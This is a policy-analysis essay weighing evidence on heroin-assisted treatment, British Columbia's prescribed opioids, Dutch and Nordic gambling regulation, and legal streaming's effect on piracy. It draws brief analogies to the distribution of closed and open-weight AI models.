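The first large Swiss study followed 1,035 people who entered treatment between 1994 and 1996. It had no comparison group, partly because the researchers struggled to recruit people for the treatments without heroin. Researchers in at least seven countries have run randomised trials, most of them comparing clinic heroin with oral methadone. In the small Swiss trial, in Geneva, the comparison group spent six months on a waiting list, mostly taking methadone. The table covers six of these countries, and all its figures except England's come from Strang and colleagues' review.

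| Study | People enrolled | Length | Street heroin use, or nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cohort, 1994–96 | 1,035 | 12–18 months | Daily use fell from 81% to 6% among those who stayed at least a year |
| Switzerland, 1998 | 51 | 6 months | 4% used daily, against 48% of the comparison group |
| Netherlands, injected heroin, 2003 | 174 | 12 months | 56% improved on a combined measure of health and social functioning, against 31% |
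| Netherlands, inhaled heroin, 2003 | 375 | 12 months | 50% improved on the same measure, against 27% |
| Spain, 2006 | 62 | 9 months | 8 days of use in the past month, against 17 |
| Germany, 2007 | 1,015 | 12 months | 69% cut their use without using more cocaine, against 55% |
| Canada (NAOMI), 2009 | 251 | 12 months | 5 days of use in the past month, against 12 |
| England (RIOTT), 2010 | 127 | 6 months | 72% had at least half their urine samples free of street heroin, against 27% |

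In NAOMI, which ran in Vancouver and Montreal, patients on prescribed heroin went from using street heroin 27 days a month to 5, while patients on methadone went from 27 days to 12. Prescribed heroin therefore reduced street use by about seven more days a month than methadone did, a large effect equal to more than half of the use that remained on methadone. Without the methadone group, the results could make it look as if prescribed heroin accounted for the full 22-day fall.

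England's trial has the most reliable measure because it did not depend on patients' own reports. Street heroin contains impurities that pharmaceutical heroin lacks, so a urine test can distinguish the two. The trial, *Supervised injectable heroin or injectable methadone versus optimised oral methadone* (2010), enrolled people who had been on oral treatment for at least six months and still injected street heroin on at least half of days. Only 39% of a third group, who were given methadone to inject, passed the urine test. Supervised injection therefore doesn't seem to explain most of heroin's advantage, although the researchers had not designed the trial to compare the two injected drugs.

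The German trial found a smaller advantage for heroin because its methadone patients did well too. About half of the participants were already on methadone and not responding to it, and the rest had been treated for addiction before but were not in treatment. Over half of those assigned to methadone met the trial's standard for reduced drug use. Some people who had not responded to methadone before may have needed only a better dose or more support.

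Patients in all of these trials knew which drug they were getting, and those who had hoped for heroin may have been disappointed. In Germany and England, people assigned to methadone were more likely never to start treatment. This partly explains why 67% of Germany's heroin group stayed for the full year, compared with only 40% of its methadone group. Among those who started treatment, 68% of the heroin group and 56% of the methadone group stayed.

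When the Dutch trials ended, patients had to stop taking the prescribed heroin, and 94 of the 115 who had responded to it deteriorated rapidly, according to *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*. This deterioration is harder to attribute to disappointment. Where programmes continued, 56% of patients were still in treatment after four years in the Netherlands, and 40% after six years in Switzerland.

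Reviews that pool the trials support prescribing heroin to people for whom methadone has failed. *Heroin maintenance for chronic heroin-dependent individuals* (Ferri, Davoli and Perucci, 2011), a Cochrane review, covered eight trials with 2,007 patients. It concluded that adding heroin to methadone reduces illicit drug use, crime and imprisonment and helps keep patients in treatment. But in the three trials that reported medication-related adverse events, 30 of 189 heroin patients had them, compared with none of 184 methadone patients. The review therefore recommended heroin only for people for whom maintenance treatment had already failed.

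The newest synthesis, *Oral and injectable opioid agonist treatments for people who use street opioids* (Bansback, Tam and colleagues, 2025), combined 24 trials of several drugs. One was a later Belgian trial that compared heroin plus methadone with methadone alone in 74 people. The odds of staying in treatment were 3.7 times as high on heroin plus methadone as on high-dose methadone alone, and fewer patients on the combination took part in crime. Bansback and colleagues rated seven of the trials at high risk of bias.

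### A few heavy users and a large share of the market

These results cover only the patients' own purchases. If a dealer loses a customer to a clinic and finds another, the patient is better off but the market is no smaller. None of the trials measured the market, and Swiss officials consistently denied that their programme could affect it, because it treated only 3–5% of the country's regular heroin users.

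Killias and Aebi, two criminologists at the University of Lausanne, thought the officials should have considered how much each user consumed, because a few people often consume much of a drug. They noted that 5% of drinkers might account for half of all the alcohol sold. Switzerland had about 30,000 regular users of hard drugs, and about 3,000 of them were dependent enough to qualify for prescribed heroin. They speculated that these 3,000 accounted for 30–60% of demand on the illegal market.

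No measurement supports that range, and its upper end is hard to believe. If a tenth of users buy 30% of the heroin, each buys about four times as much as each of the others, which is plausible. If they buy 60%, each buys more than 13 times as much. Drinkers can differ that widely because most drink little, but regular heroin users probably differ less. However, about 15,000 Swiss users were on methadone, and many of them may have bought very little street heroin, which could widen the gap.

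The programme also never reached 3,000 patients in the period these studies cover. It had about 1,000 places in the 1990s, 800 of them for heroin, and Strang and colleagues counted 1,400 patients around 2012. If the 3,000 accounted for 30–60% of demand and the patients were typical of that group, 1,400 patients would have accounted for 14–28%, still a large share for about 5% of users.

The other half of the argument is that prescription reduced the number of sellers. Foreign gangs had taken over importing and wholesale, but they relied on Swiss users to sell heroin to friends and introduce new people to it. Many of the clinics' patients had done this to pay for their own supply, so those who stopped buying often stopped selling too. In Killias and Aebi's data, 43% of patients had sold hard drugs in the six months before treatment, and 10% did so in the first six months of treatment.

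The randomised Geneva trial supports this. Reported income from dealing fell from 3,372 Swiss francs to 331 among patients on prescribed heroin and rose from 3,123 to 4,931 in the comparison group. With only 51 people in the trial, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

It is less clear whether losing these sellers disrupted the market. Criminologists commonly assume that someone soon replaces any dealer who leaves. Killias and Aebi countered that the importers had few Swiss contacts and would struggle to find new users, especially outside the cities. Their evidence was anecdotal and came from Zurich police officers, who told them that dealers had moved from the street into apartments and were using addicts to find customers. This suggests that the market had become harder for buyers to reach, but also that dealers had adapted.

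Heroin prices don't show clearly whether prescription shrank the street market. Killias and Aebi reported that the price of a gram fell from at least 500 francs before 1990 to about 70 by the end of the 1990s. Either a loss of customers or the arrival of new suppliers could have caused this. Killias and Aebi acknowledged that the fall had begun before prescription started in 1994, and that countries without heroin prescription had seen the same trend. Lower prices can also lead the remaining users to buy more, which would offset part of any fall in demand.

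### New heroin users in Zurich

Another way to look for an effect on the market is to count new heroin users. In a 2006 study in *The Lancet*, Carlos Nordt and Rudolf Stohler did this for the canton of Zurich, home to about a quarter of Swiss heroin users. Swissinfo's *Heroin loses its attraction* reports that they knew the first year of regular use for 7,256 people who had received methadone or another substitute there since 1991. From this they estimated how many people started each year, allowing for those who had not yet sought treatment.

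The estimated number of new heroin users rose to about 850 in 1990 and fell to about 150 in 2002. Nordt and Stohler knew of no other place where new heroin use had fallen so far within a decade. The decline disproves the fear that treating addiction medically must attract more people to heroin by making it seem less dangerous.

This evidence doesn't show that prescribed heroin caused the decline in new heroin use. New use peaked four years before the first heroin clinics opened, so the clinics could have contributed only to the later part of the decline. Four other explanations fit the timing at least as well.

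Zurich made methadone much easier to get in 1991, just after the peak, and nationally it reached about 15 times as many people as prescribed heroin did. If removing customers and user-dealers shrank the market, methadone probably accounted for most of the reduction. But *Low-threshold methadone treatment, heroin price, police activity and incidence of heroin use* (Nordt and Stohler, 2009) reports that the price of street heroin had already fallen from 700 francs to 60 during the 1980s, which neither programme can explain.

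Policing is another possible explanation. Recorded offences for using or possessing heroin rose from 1991 and peaked in 1997, two years after the last open drug scene closed. If police had been restricting the supply, the price of heroin should have risen, but it did not. Nordt and Stohler thought policing may have helped stop open scenes from returning, which could have made heroin less visible to people who had never tried it. They found no close relationship between policing, prices and the number of new users.

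Heroin use may also have spread until few potential new users were left, because it passes between friends and each group of friends contains only so many people willing to try it. Younger people may have been put off by seeing what heroin did to earlier users. Drug Policy Facts' *Heroin-Assisted Treatment and Decline in Problematic Heroin Use* quotes Nordt and Stohler on both explanations, neither of which depends on a change in policy.

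Regional trends favour these broader explanations. Killias and Aebi expected the loss of user-dealers to matter most in rural areas, where importers had few contacts. But new heroin use followed the same trend in the rural and urban parts of Zurich, according to a passage from the 2006 study in Drug Policy Facts' *Decline in Incidence of Heroin Use*. Across Switzerland, heroin use peaked at about the same time in cantons with and without open drug scenes.

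Nordt told Swiss radio that people had come to regard heroin use as an illness for doctors to treat, which made the drug less attractive. The clinics may have encouraged that view, but methadone treatment would have done so too. The Swiss evidence therefore indicates that the patients used much less street heroin, and that prescribed heroin contributed at most modestly to the market's decline.

### Take-home opioids in British Columbia

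British Columbia began its programme in March 2020, so that people who used drugs could isolate during the pandemic without going into withdrawal. The province later used it to separate people from a street supply contaminated with fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin. It first called the programme "prescribed safer supply" and now calls it "prescribed alternatives". Doctors mostly prescribed hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller, and many patients could take it home and use it unsupervised.

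Studies disagree about the results, partly because they measure different people. A 2024 study in the *British Medical Journal* (Slaunwhite et al.) looked at people who received the drugs. Receiving a prescribed opioid was associated with a 61% lower risk of death, and receiving it on four or more days with a 91% lower risk during the following week, according to the B.C. Ministry of Health (2025). But the prescriptions were not randomly assigned, and people who collect medicine on four or more days may already have more stable lives than those who don't.

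The B.C. Ministry of Health's *Access to Prescribed Alternatives in British Columbia* (2025) summarises two province-wide studies by Nguyen and colleagues, published in 2024 and 2025. Opioid-related hospital admissions rose after the programme began, without a corresponding rise in deaths. The programme could have protected its patients while leaked tablets harmed other people. But the pandemic and changes in the street supply came at the same time, and province-wide admissions data can't show whether people took tablets prescribed to someone else.

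Officials were slow to acknowledge the diversion. In early 2024 the province's solicitor general and a senior police officer said there was no evidence that it was widespread. In February 2025 an opposition party leaked a ministry briefing. According to Capital Daily, the briefing reported that a "significant portion" of the prescribed opioids was being diverted and that traffickers were selling them within the province, across Canada and abroad. Investigators suspected more than 60 pharmacies of offering patients illegal incentives. The ministry confirmed the document was authentic but has not published an estimate of the share diverted.

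The choice of drug probably made leakage worse. The ministry acknowledges in its policy document that hydromorphone does not meet many patients' needs as a substitute for the street supply. Someone used to fentanyl who gets a weaker drug has a reason to sell it and spend the money on fentanyl, in the market the sanctioned supply was supposed to replace. Hydromorphone is not always a poor substitute. *Yet they failed to do so* reports that NAOMI participants who injected it could not tell it from heroin, but they injected it under supervision and were replacing heroin, not fentanyl.

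In February 2025 British Columbia required new patients to take every dose in front of a health professional, and it extended the rule to existing patients from 30 December. The health minister told The Tyee (2025) that officials had been working on the change for months and were not reacting to the leak. Exemptions are limited to stable patients who live far from a pharmacy or whose work or studies clash with its hours, and to patients starting a treatment such as methadone. Doctors test exempt patients' urine, and the absence of the prescribed drug counts as possible evidence that the patient is selling it.

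Witnessed doses are harder to divert to the street market, but some patients may leave the program. The Discourse's *‘Like a bomb dropping’* reports doctors' fears that patients would go back to street drugs and overdose. The number of people receiving hydromorphone fell from more than 4,500 in March 2023 to about 2,200 in July 2025. Most of that period came before the new supervision rule, so the rule alone can't explain the fall.

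British Columbia's programme shows how a sanctioned supply can leak when patients leave with the drug and prefer what dealers sell. It isn't a clean test of supervision, because it differed from the heroin clinics in the drug, the patients and the competing street supply. AI services can leak in a similar way, since even a customer who has passed an identity check can share the answers or use them to train a copy of the model.

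### The cost of being watched

Supervised patients have to visit a clinic several times a day, which is hard if they have a job or live far away. Patients in ordinary opioid treatment often find the controls against leakage degrading, according to *Leaving the Norwegian opioid maintenance treatment program*, and this burden has made it harder to keep people in treatment. Supervision may be one reason Norway's heroin clinics had far fewer patients than originally estimated. *It's a delicate balance* reports that they had 109 patients in November 2024, compared with an estimate of up to 300.

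The visits may also help reduce crime. According to Drug Policy Facts' *Heroin-Assisted Treatment and Crime Reduction*, Ribeaud suggested in a 2004 study of the Swiss programme that attending two or three times a day gave patients a stable routine and kept them away from open drug scenes. If so, a take-home version of the same drug would reduce crime less, even if none of it reached the street market.

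People accept these conditions because they badly need heroin and the clinic supplies it without the risks of the street. Occasional users don't have that need, and the entry rules would exclude them anyway. Those rules limit market expansion because nearly everyone admitted already uses heroin heavily, so a prescribed dose is likely to replace a street dose. If clinics admitted anyone who asked, some of their heroin would go to people who would otherwise have used less or none.

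Cannabis shops, by contrast, need to attract millions of people with mild preferences, so they have to be cheap and convenient, and they can't supervise how customers use what they buy. They can take much of a market, as Canada's did, but they also bring in new consumption. A heroin clinic can have a high displacement ratio and still leave most of the market untouched, unless its few patients account for a large share of demand.

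Supervised heroin has remained a very small part of drug treatment in Europe. Around 2012, the European Union had about 1,000 patients on supervised heroin and 1.3 million problem opioid users, more than half of whom were receiving substitutes such as methadone. The EU's drugs agency, the EMCDDA, concluded that supervised heroin was a useful addition to treatment but "not a solution for the heroin problem".

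## Gambling monopolies and licences in northern Europe

About nine in ten online gamblers in the Netherlands use legal sites, but illegal sites take between two-fifths and a half of the money gamblers lose. In 2024 the Dutch regulator required legal sites to limit their customers' deposits, so the Netherlands is the closest test of whether protective rules drive away the customers who most need protection. Heavy losers seem to be concentrated on illegal sites, but it is much less clear that the rules caused this.

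A licensed gambling site resembles a closed AI service more than a cannabis shop does. It checks who its customers are, monitors what they do, limits some of them and refuses others. An unlicensed site offers similar games with few of these controls, and a customer can reach it on the same phone.

### How regulators estimate channelisation

Regulators calculate channelisation, the licensed share of the market, by counting either gamblers or money. The money is usually gross gaming revenue, the amount customers lose (stakes minus winnings paid out). Licensed companies have to report this revenue, but unlicensed companies report nothing, so every channelisation figure combines a reliable number for the legal market with an estimate for the rest.

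Surveys ask people where they gamble. Respondents may hide illegal gambling or not realise that a site has no licence, and surveys tend to miss the few people who gamble most. Another method is to count visits to unlicensed sites and convert them into spending. This avoids relying on memory or honesty but requires an assumption about how much a visitor spends. Commercial firms such as H2 Gambling Capital also sell revenue estimates, which outsiders find hard to check.

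The choice of method can affect the measured channelisation rate more than a year's change in the market does. SBC News' *Sweden’s channelisation rate falls as black market users cite better incentives* (2026) reports that Sweden's official rate for 2025, 84%, is the average of 89% from surveys and 78% from web traffic. The Swedish regulator, Spelinspektionen, calculated 86% for 2023, according to its *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), and 85% for 2024. The official rate therefore fell by two percentage points in two years, while the two methods differ by eleven points for 2025 alone. The 2024 estimate left out H2's data, according to SoloAzar's *Gambling Authority’s Latest Report Highlights Ongoing Channelization Issues in Sweden* (2025), so the small decline may partly reflect a change of sources.

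Definitions of channelisation also differ. Sweden's figure covers the part of the market where licensed companies compete, and would be higher if it included the state's lotteries. Swedish law applies only to sites aimed at Swedish customers, so not all unlicensed online gambling is illegal there (Spelinspektionen, 2025). Counting only the illegal sites as outside supply gives a higher channelisation rate than counting every unlicensed site.

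### Monopolies in Norway and Finland

Norway reserves most gambling for a state-owned company, Norsk Tipping, and horse betting for a foundation, Norsk Rikstoto. Norsk Tipping requires customers to identify themselves and caps their monthly losses. The Norwegian regulator, Lotteritilsynet, reviews how well both operators protect gamblers and channel them to legal games, most recently in *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026).

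Norway also tries to keep gamblers away from unlicensed companies. It has banned banks from handling payments to these companies since 2010, and since January 2025 the regulator has been able to order internet providers to block their websites. Gamblers can get around the payment ban by using an intermediary whose name doesn't reveal the purpose, and around the blocking by using a different service to look up the site's address. The company can also move its site to a new address. These obstacles may deter casual gamblers, but people who gamble every day have more reason to learn the workarounds.

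An older Norwegian policy is better evidence on whether restrictions must drive gamblers elsewhere. In July 2007 Norway removed all slot machines, and the state monopoly later introduced a smaller number of machines with built-in limits. The Norwegian researcher Ingeborg Lund surveyed machine gamblers before and after the removal. They gambled less and had fewer gambling problems afterwards, and there was little sign that they had switched to other games. Online casinos were less convenient then, because few people had smartphones, so the same ban would probably send more gamblers online today.

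Finland's monopoly, Veikkaus, also identifies its customers and limits their losses, but it lost much of the online market to foreign sites. The Finnish competition authority estimated that by the early 2020s Veikkaus received only about half of what Finns spent on online gambling. Finland began blocking payments to some foreign gambling companies in 2023, and in December 2025 parliament passed a law to end the online monopoly. Private companies are due to start offering online betting and casino games under licence in July 2027, while Veikkaus will keep the lotteries and physical slot machines.

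### Licences in Sweden

Sweden made the same change in January 2019. It wanted 90% of gambling spending to go to licensed companies but hadn't reached that target by 2024, according to SBC News' *Swedish inspectorate views casino as weakest link of channelisation* (2025). The licensed share for 2025, 84%, was even further below the target.

Channelisation rose sharply when Sweden introduced licences, but much of the rise came from foreign companies that already served Swedes. Once these companies obtained licences, their existing customers were gambling legally without having changed sites. The state also gained some control over the companies, which now had to identify customers and turn away people who had excluded themselves. But licensing existing suppliers differs from persuading gamblers to switch sites, and it works only if those suppliers want a licence.

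In Sweden, channelisation is lowest for online casino games. Swedish law lets a licensed casino give each customer only one bonus, when they first play, while an unlicensed casino can offer the same kinds of slot games with more bonuses. SBC News reports that people who use unlicensed sites often mention better incentives and betting with "skins", decorative video game items that players can trade for money. A licensed company can improve its website or its odds, but it can't match these offers unless the rules change.

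### Most Dutch gamblers, but not most of the money they lose

The Netherlands began licensing online gambling in October 2021. A month later its regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, stopped tolerating foreign companies that served Dutch customers without a licence. Several big brands withdrew and applied for licences. The crackdown worked partly because the legal market was opening at the same time, so these companies had a future legal business to lose.

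To estimate the number of gamblers, the regulator buys data from a panel of about 6,000 people who let a research firm's software record which sites and apps they use. This method doesn't rely on people to report their own gambling, but the sample is small because only about 300 of them gamble online. To estimate the illegal sites' revenue, the regulator starts from how often people search for them on Google.

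In the raw search data for 2024 and 2025, the illegal market appeared to quadruple within a few months and then halve, according to the Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026). The spikes came from three operators that the regulator suspected of manipulating their search volumes, so it removed them from the data. The resulting trend is more believable, but it leaves out any real customers those three sites had.

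According to the corrected estimate, the legal share of revenue was 53% in the second half of 2025. The legal share of gamblers was 91% counting only people who used no illegal sites, or 95% including those who used both legal and illegal sites. The table shows what these estimates imply for an average month. The roughly 20,000 people who used both appear in both columns. The illegal revenue and average losses were calculated from the regulator's rounded figures.

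| Second half of 2025 | Legal sites | Illegal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gamblers in an average month | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Total losses per month | €100 million | €89 million |
| Average loss per gambler | €200 | €1,780 |

On these figures, the average customer of an illegal site loses about nine times as much as the average customer of a legal one. The Kansspelautoriteit also concluded that illegal gamblers probably lose much more. On legal sites, only 0.6% of accounts lost more than €1,000 in a month, and they produced 15% of revenue. Even allowing for people with several accounts, the typical loss on an illegal site would be extreme for the legal market.

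The €1,780 average loss is probably too high. If the panel's 300 gamblers split in the same proportions as the national estimate, only about 30 used illegal sites. People who lose thousands of euros a month on illegal sites also seem unlikely to let a research firm track their phones. If there were really 100,000 illegal gamblers, their average loss would be €890. That is still more than four times the legal average, so undercounting could explain the whole gap only if the panel missed a very large number of illegal gamblers.

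The estimate of illegal revenue is also uncertain. In October 2026 the regulator estimated the legal share of revenue for the whole of 2025 at 59% (Evans, 2026, *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*). With that share and the same 50,000 gamblers, the average illegal loss would be about €1,400 a month, seven times the legal average.

### Did the deposit limits drive heavy gamblers away?

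Since October 2024, adults who want to deposit more than €700 a month, net of withdrawals, with a Dutch licensed site have had to show that they can afford it. The threshold is €300 for young adults. SBC News (2026) reports that the limits significantly reduced what high-value customers spent.

Legal revenue fell from €697 million in the second half of 2024 (Kansspelautoriteit, 2025) to €600 million in the following half-year. The average legal gambler's monthly loss fell from €160 in the first half of 2024 to €117 in the first half of 2025. *Effecten op de kansspelmarkt*, an official Dutch review, found that the number of people with high losses fell sharply. A fall in demand across Europe doesn't explain the decline, because the European Union's licensed online market grew by 11% in 2025, according to H2.

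Some of this lost revenue was money people stopped gambling, which was the purpose of the limits. Some of it probably went to illegal sites. If all of it had gone there, the limits would have protected almost no one. Nobody has tracked individual heavy gamblers to see where they went after leaving the legal sites.

Changes in channelisation by money can't show whether a limit drove gamblers to illegal sites, because the rate also falls if the limit works and they stop gambling. Suppose illegal sites took €530 million in both half-years. When legal revenue fell from €697 million to €600 million, the legal share would have fallen from 57% to 53%, even though no one had moved to an illegal site.

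The limits apply separately at each company, and the legal sites' records show that Dutch gamblers have responded by using more companies. The average legal gambler visited 2.8 licensed sites in the second half of 2024 and 3.2 a year later. The number of accounts in use rose to 1.38 million a month in the second half of 2025, even as the number of gamblers fell slightly. The Kansspelautoriteit suspects that some people open extra accounts to get around the limits. This weakens the protection, but it also lets them keep gambling heavily without leaving the licensed market.

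In 2025 the Dutch government proposed a single limit that would apply across all licensed companies. It would be much harder to avoid legally, so it would be a more severe test of whether heavy gamblers leave the licensed market. The effects measured so far come from limits that a determined gambler can avoid by opening a second account.

Some gamblers seem to have left the licensed market already. The regulator found that the number who use only illegal sites seemed to have grown by late 2025, while the number who use both legal and illegal sites had not grown as much. But the panel contains very few people who use only illegal sites. The regulator also describes the decline in channelisation as a slow, long-term trend, which suggests that the limits are not its only cause.

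The revenue estimates conflict on whether illegal revenue rose or fell. The regulator first estimated the legal share for the first half of 2025 at about 49%, then revised it to 56% with better data. Its spring 2026 report described steady growth in illegal revenue. But in the October figures, the legal share rose from 54% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Legal revenue fell that year, so if those two figures are comparable, illegal revenue must have fallen even faster. That would be strong evidence against the idea that the limits simply moved heavy gambling to illegal sites. Given how much the estimates have changed, it is safer to conclude that the size of any such shift is unknown.

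### The tax increases

The Dutch government raised its gambling tax soon after the limits began, from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and then to 37.8% in January 2026, according to the Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). Gambling companies pay the tax out of their gross revenue, so gamblers notice it only if companies offer worse odds, smaller bonuses or fewer games, whereas a cannabis tax shows up directly in the price.

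The first tax increase came three months after the deposit limits, so it is hard to separate their effects on revenue. *Effecten op de kansspelmarkt* found no notable fall in channelisation, measured by the number of gamblers, after the tax rose. Three licensed companies announced they would leave the market, citing the tax as one reason, but the market as a whole did not shrink further, with revenue in the second half of 2025 about the same as in the first.

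Revenue then grew by about 11% in the first half of 2026, to around €670 million, despite the second tax increase. Evans reports that the regulator linked the growth to the men's football World Cup. Sports betting accounted for most of the growth, but casino revenue also rose, by about 5%. The higher tax may still harm the legal companies over time by leaving them less to spend on their products, but so far it has not caused a sudden drop like the one that followed the deposit limits.

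### Gamblers who have excluded themselves

Some people ask to be barred from gambling. In the Netherlands, licensed online companies, casinos and slot-machine arcades must check a national exclusion register called Cruks before they let anyone play. People register for at least six months. On 30 January 2026 the register listed 111,534 people, most of whom had joined voluntarily. Sweden's equivalent, Spelpaus, listed 134,484 people in 2025, according to Spelinspektionen's *Årsredovisning 2025*.

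A licensed site cannot win these people back by improving its products, because it must refuse them. They can stop gambling or go elsewhere. Unlicensed sites that ignore the register have a ready market in them, since they already find it hard to stop.

Some self-excluded gamblers do go elsewhere. In a survey of nearly 1,000 Swedish online gamblers published in 2020, the addiction researchers Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff found that 7% had excluded themselves through Spelpaus. Of those, 38% (fewer than 30 people) said they had gambled anyway, most commonly on online casino games. That percentage is a poor estimate for everyone on the register, because the group was small and the survey reached only people who had gambled online in the past year, missing anyone who had excluded themselves and stopped for good.

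Dutch figures give a rough upper limit on the share of registered people who gamble on illegal online sites in a given month. About 30,000 people a month gamble only on illegal sites, and they would make up 27% of the register if all of them were on it. Adding everyone who uses both legal and illegal sites brings the total to 50,000 people and the limit to 45%, but many of these people are surely not registered. Unless the panel badly undercounts illegal gamblers, most registered people do not gamble on illegal online sites in a given month.

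The register also has high turnover. In December 2025, about 10,500 people joined and 9,000 left. Some of those who left rejoined immediately so that they would be locked out for another six months. This suggests that many people value being refused, even though they know other sites exist. A self-exclusion register can therefore protect people who want help to stop, without controlling the outside supply.

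### What the industry and the regulators want from the numbers

The gambling industry argues that protective rules backfire because heavy gamblers who are limited on a licensed site move to one with no limits, no addiction checks and no duty to pay Dutch or Swedish tax. The argument is plausible, and it fits the Dutch data, in which licensed sites have a larger share of gamblers than of the money gambled. But the companies also have a commercial reason to make it. Deposit limits reduce their revenue whether customers leave or simply lose less, so the industry benefits from a low estimate of channelisation, which makes the limits look harmful. The Swedish operators' association, BOS, disputed the official estimate for 2024 and pointed to the missing H2 data, SoloAzar reports.

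The Dutch regulator, by contrast, stresses what the rules achieved on legal sites, which the large majority of gamblers use. In its annual report, the Kansspelautoriteit (2026) credits the rules with reducing losses per account. It also argues for action against illegal sites and, like the industry, warns that people who use them are much less well protected.

Regulators have their own interest in the numbers. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Toezichtagenda 2026* (2026) sets a target of keeping at least 90% of gamblers with legal companies, which the regulator was already meeting. It would have missed a 90% target for money, like Sweden's, by a wide margin. To its credit, the regulator publishes the shares of both gamblers and money. But it can meet its target even if the few people who lose the most, for whom its rules were written, all leave the legal companies.

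A low figure can also help a regulator that wants more powers or more support from other countries. Tupikova (2026), in *KSA Chairman*, reports that the Kansspelautoriteit's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, said in September 2026 that it was "naïve" to think a national regulator could beat a cross-border illegal market. The most reliable evidence is the licensed companies' records, which neither side can easily dispute, but they don't cover what customers do after they leave.

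### Blocking or better products?

Better legal products seem to have moved more ordinary gamblers to legal sites than blocking has. Sweden brought most online gambling under licence without the website blocking that Norway adopted in 2025, mainly by letting many companies offer the games people already played. Finland's single supplier lost about half of online spending. Payment blocking came late in Finland, though, so this comparison is better evidence that choice attracts gamblers than that blocking is weak. Norway already had its monopoly when it began blocking payments in 2010, but a before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of blocking because online gambling was also changing quickly as smartphones spread.

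The comparison also overstates the effect of licensing, because companies such as those in Sweden brought their existing customers with them when they became licensed. In the Netherlands, the threat of losing a future licence probably helped to drive out well-known foreign brands in 2021. Neither case is evidence that a legal site can attract large numbers of people from a competitor that stays illegal.

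Heavy gamblers are harder to attract with better products because many of them want a site without limits, so drawing them away from illegal sites would depend more on enforcement. The Netherlands has increasingly targeted the businesses that illegal sites depend on. In January 2026 the Kansspelautoriteit (2026) planned to talk with large technology companies about detecting and removing illegal gambling content, and to investigate advertisements, search results and the websites that refer customers to casinos. It also explored with prosecutors whether banks could be held to account for illegal sites' payments, as Mertens (2026) reports in *Ksa en OM onderzochten strafrechtelijke mogelijkheden tegen PSP's*.

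These measures target the services an illegal casino depends on. It needs other companies to help it find customers, take their money and pay out their winnings, and a government may be able to reach those companies. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs none of these services once they have the file, so payment and website blocks would have little effect on local use.

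## Streaming services and pirated films and music

Legal film and music services reduce piracy even though they compete with free copies. They seem better at keeping paying customers from pirating than at winning over people who already pirate, but the evidence for that difference is weaker than it first appears.

Piracy resembles the outside supply of AI more closely than cannabis or heroin does. A pirated film, like a set of weights, costs almost nothing to copy, so it can remain available after demand falls, whereas a drug dealer might stop selling. The websites that help people find films are more vulnerable to a fall in demand because many depend on advertising. *Report reveals prevalence of rogue website advertising* (Mann, 2026) describes a study for the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) in which the firm White Bullet counted 12.7 billion advertising views on 5,671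 pirate or suspected pirate websites.

### NBC leaves iTunes and comes back

In 2007 the American television network NBC fell out with Apple, which charged the same price for nearly every episode in its iTunes store, because NBC wanted to vary the price. NBC's older shows left the store on 1 December 2007 and returned on 9 September 2008. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) used both dates to measure how much a legal shop affects piracy.

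They recorded daily downloads from Mininova, then the most popular index for BitTorrent, a system in which people copy files from one another's computers. For the two weeks before and after the removal, they compared piracy of older NBC shows with piracy of older shows from ABC, CBS and Fox, which had stayed on iTunes. Piracy of the two groups had followed the same trend beforehand, so the other networks' shows give a reasonable idea of how piracy of NBC's shows would have changed without the removal.

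Piracy of NBC's shows rose by 11.4% more than piracy of the other shows (95% confidence interval: 3.4% to 19.4%). That meant about 48,000 extra downloads a day, while iTunes had been selling about 23,000 NBC episodes a day. Each legal sale had therefore been preventing roughly two pirated downloads. The confidence interval for the extra downloads runs from 13,500 to 77,400, so this displacement ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4.

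Danaher and colleagues explain a ratio above 1 by arguing that piracy is harder to start than to continue. Learning to use BitTorrent takes effort, and breaking the law for the first time may trouble people. After that, downloading another episode takes almost no effort, so a viewer who used to buy four episodes a week might download ten.

The ratio probably overstates the change in what people watched. When a pirated file contained a whole season, the researchers counted each download of it as one download per episode. A viewer who wanted one episode and found only the full season would have added twenty or more downloads to the total.

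The removal also increased the supply of pirated shows. In the following two weeks, 147 NBC episodes appeared on Mininova for the first time, including whole seasons of *Saved by the Bell* and *Xena: Warrior Princess*. No episodes from the other networks did. BitTorrent users upload pieces of a file while they download it, so an unpopular show is available only while enough people want it. The availability of open weights on a site such as Hugging Face doesn't depend on demand in this way.

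Former iTunes customers don't seem to have turned to DVDs, the other legal option. Sales of NBC's box sets on Amazon did not change relative to those of the other networks.

### Was the damage permanent?

When NBC's shows returned to iTunes, piracy of them fell by 7.7% relative to the other networks' shows, but the drop was not statistically significant. Danaher and colleagues took the smaller change as further support for their explanation, since people who have learned to pirate don't forget how. They warned media companies that these customers might be hard to win back.

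The data can't establish that asymmetry. The new television season began in the same weeks as the return and caused large swings in piracy of older episodes. The standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 11%, so the return could have reversed the whole increase. NBC had also begun offering many shows free on Hulu, a streaming site that opened to the public in March 2008, so the return to iTunes added less legal access than it otherwise would have.

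A later study by Danaher and others found that adding shows to Hulu reduced piracy of those shows, so new legal supply can displace existing piracy as well as prevent new piracy. Still, a lasting effect is plausible enough to matter to any company that might suddenly have to cut off its customers, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Guilt may do little to stop people who are used to pirating. *The Price of Piracy* (Brazzill, McCauley and Oakley), a report for a British anti-piracy campaign, found that 42% of people who streamed illegally thought it was wrong. More than half of that group expected to continue.

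### Free television for people who pirate

NBC's removal affected people who were willing to pay. *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2017) tested whether a legal service could change the habits of people who already pirated. A large telecommunications company randomly chose households from customers who had used BitTorrent and gave them ten premium film and television channels free for 45 days. The households could watch programmes on demand, much as on Netflix.

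On average, the gift made households watch 4.6% more television and download 4.2% less data. But they were just as likely to use BitTorrent as households that had not received the channels. Price cannot explain this result, because the legal service was free.

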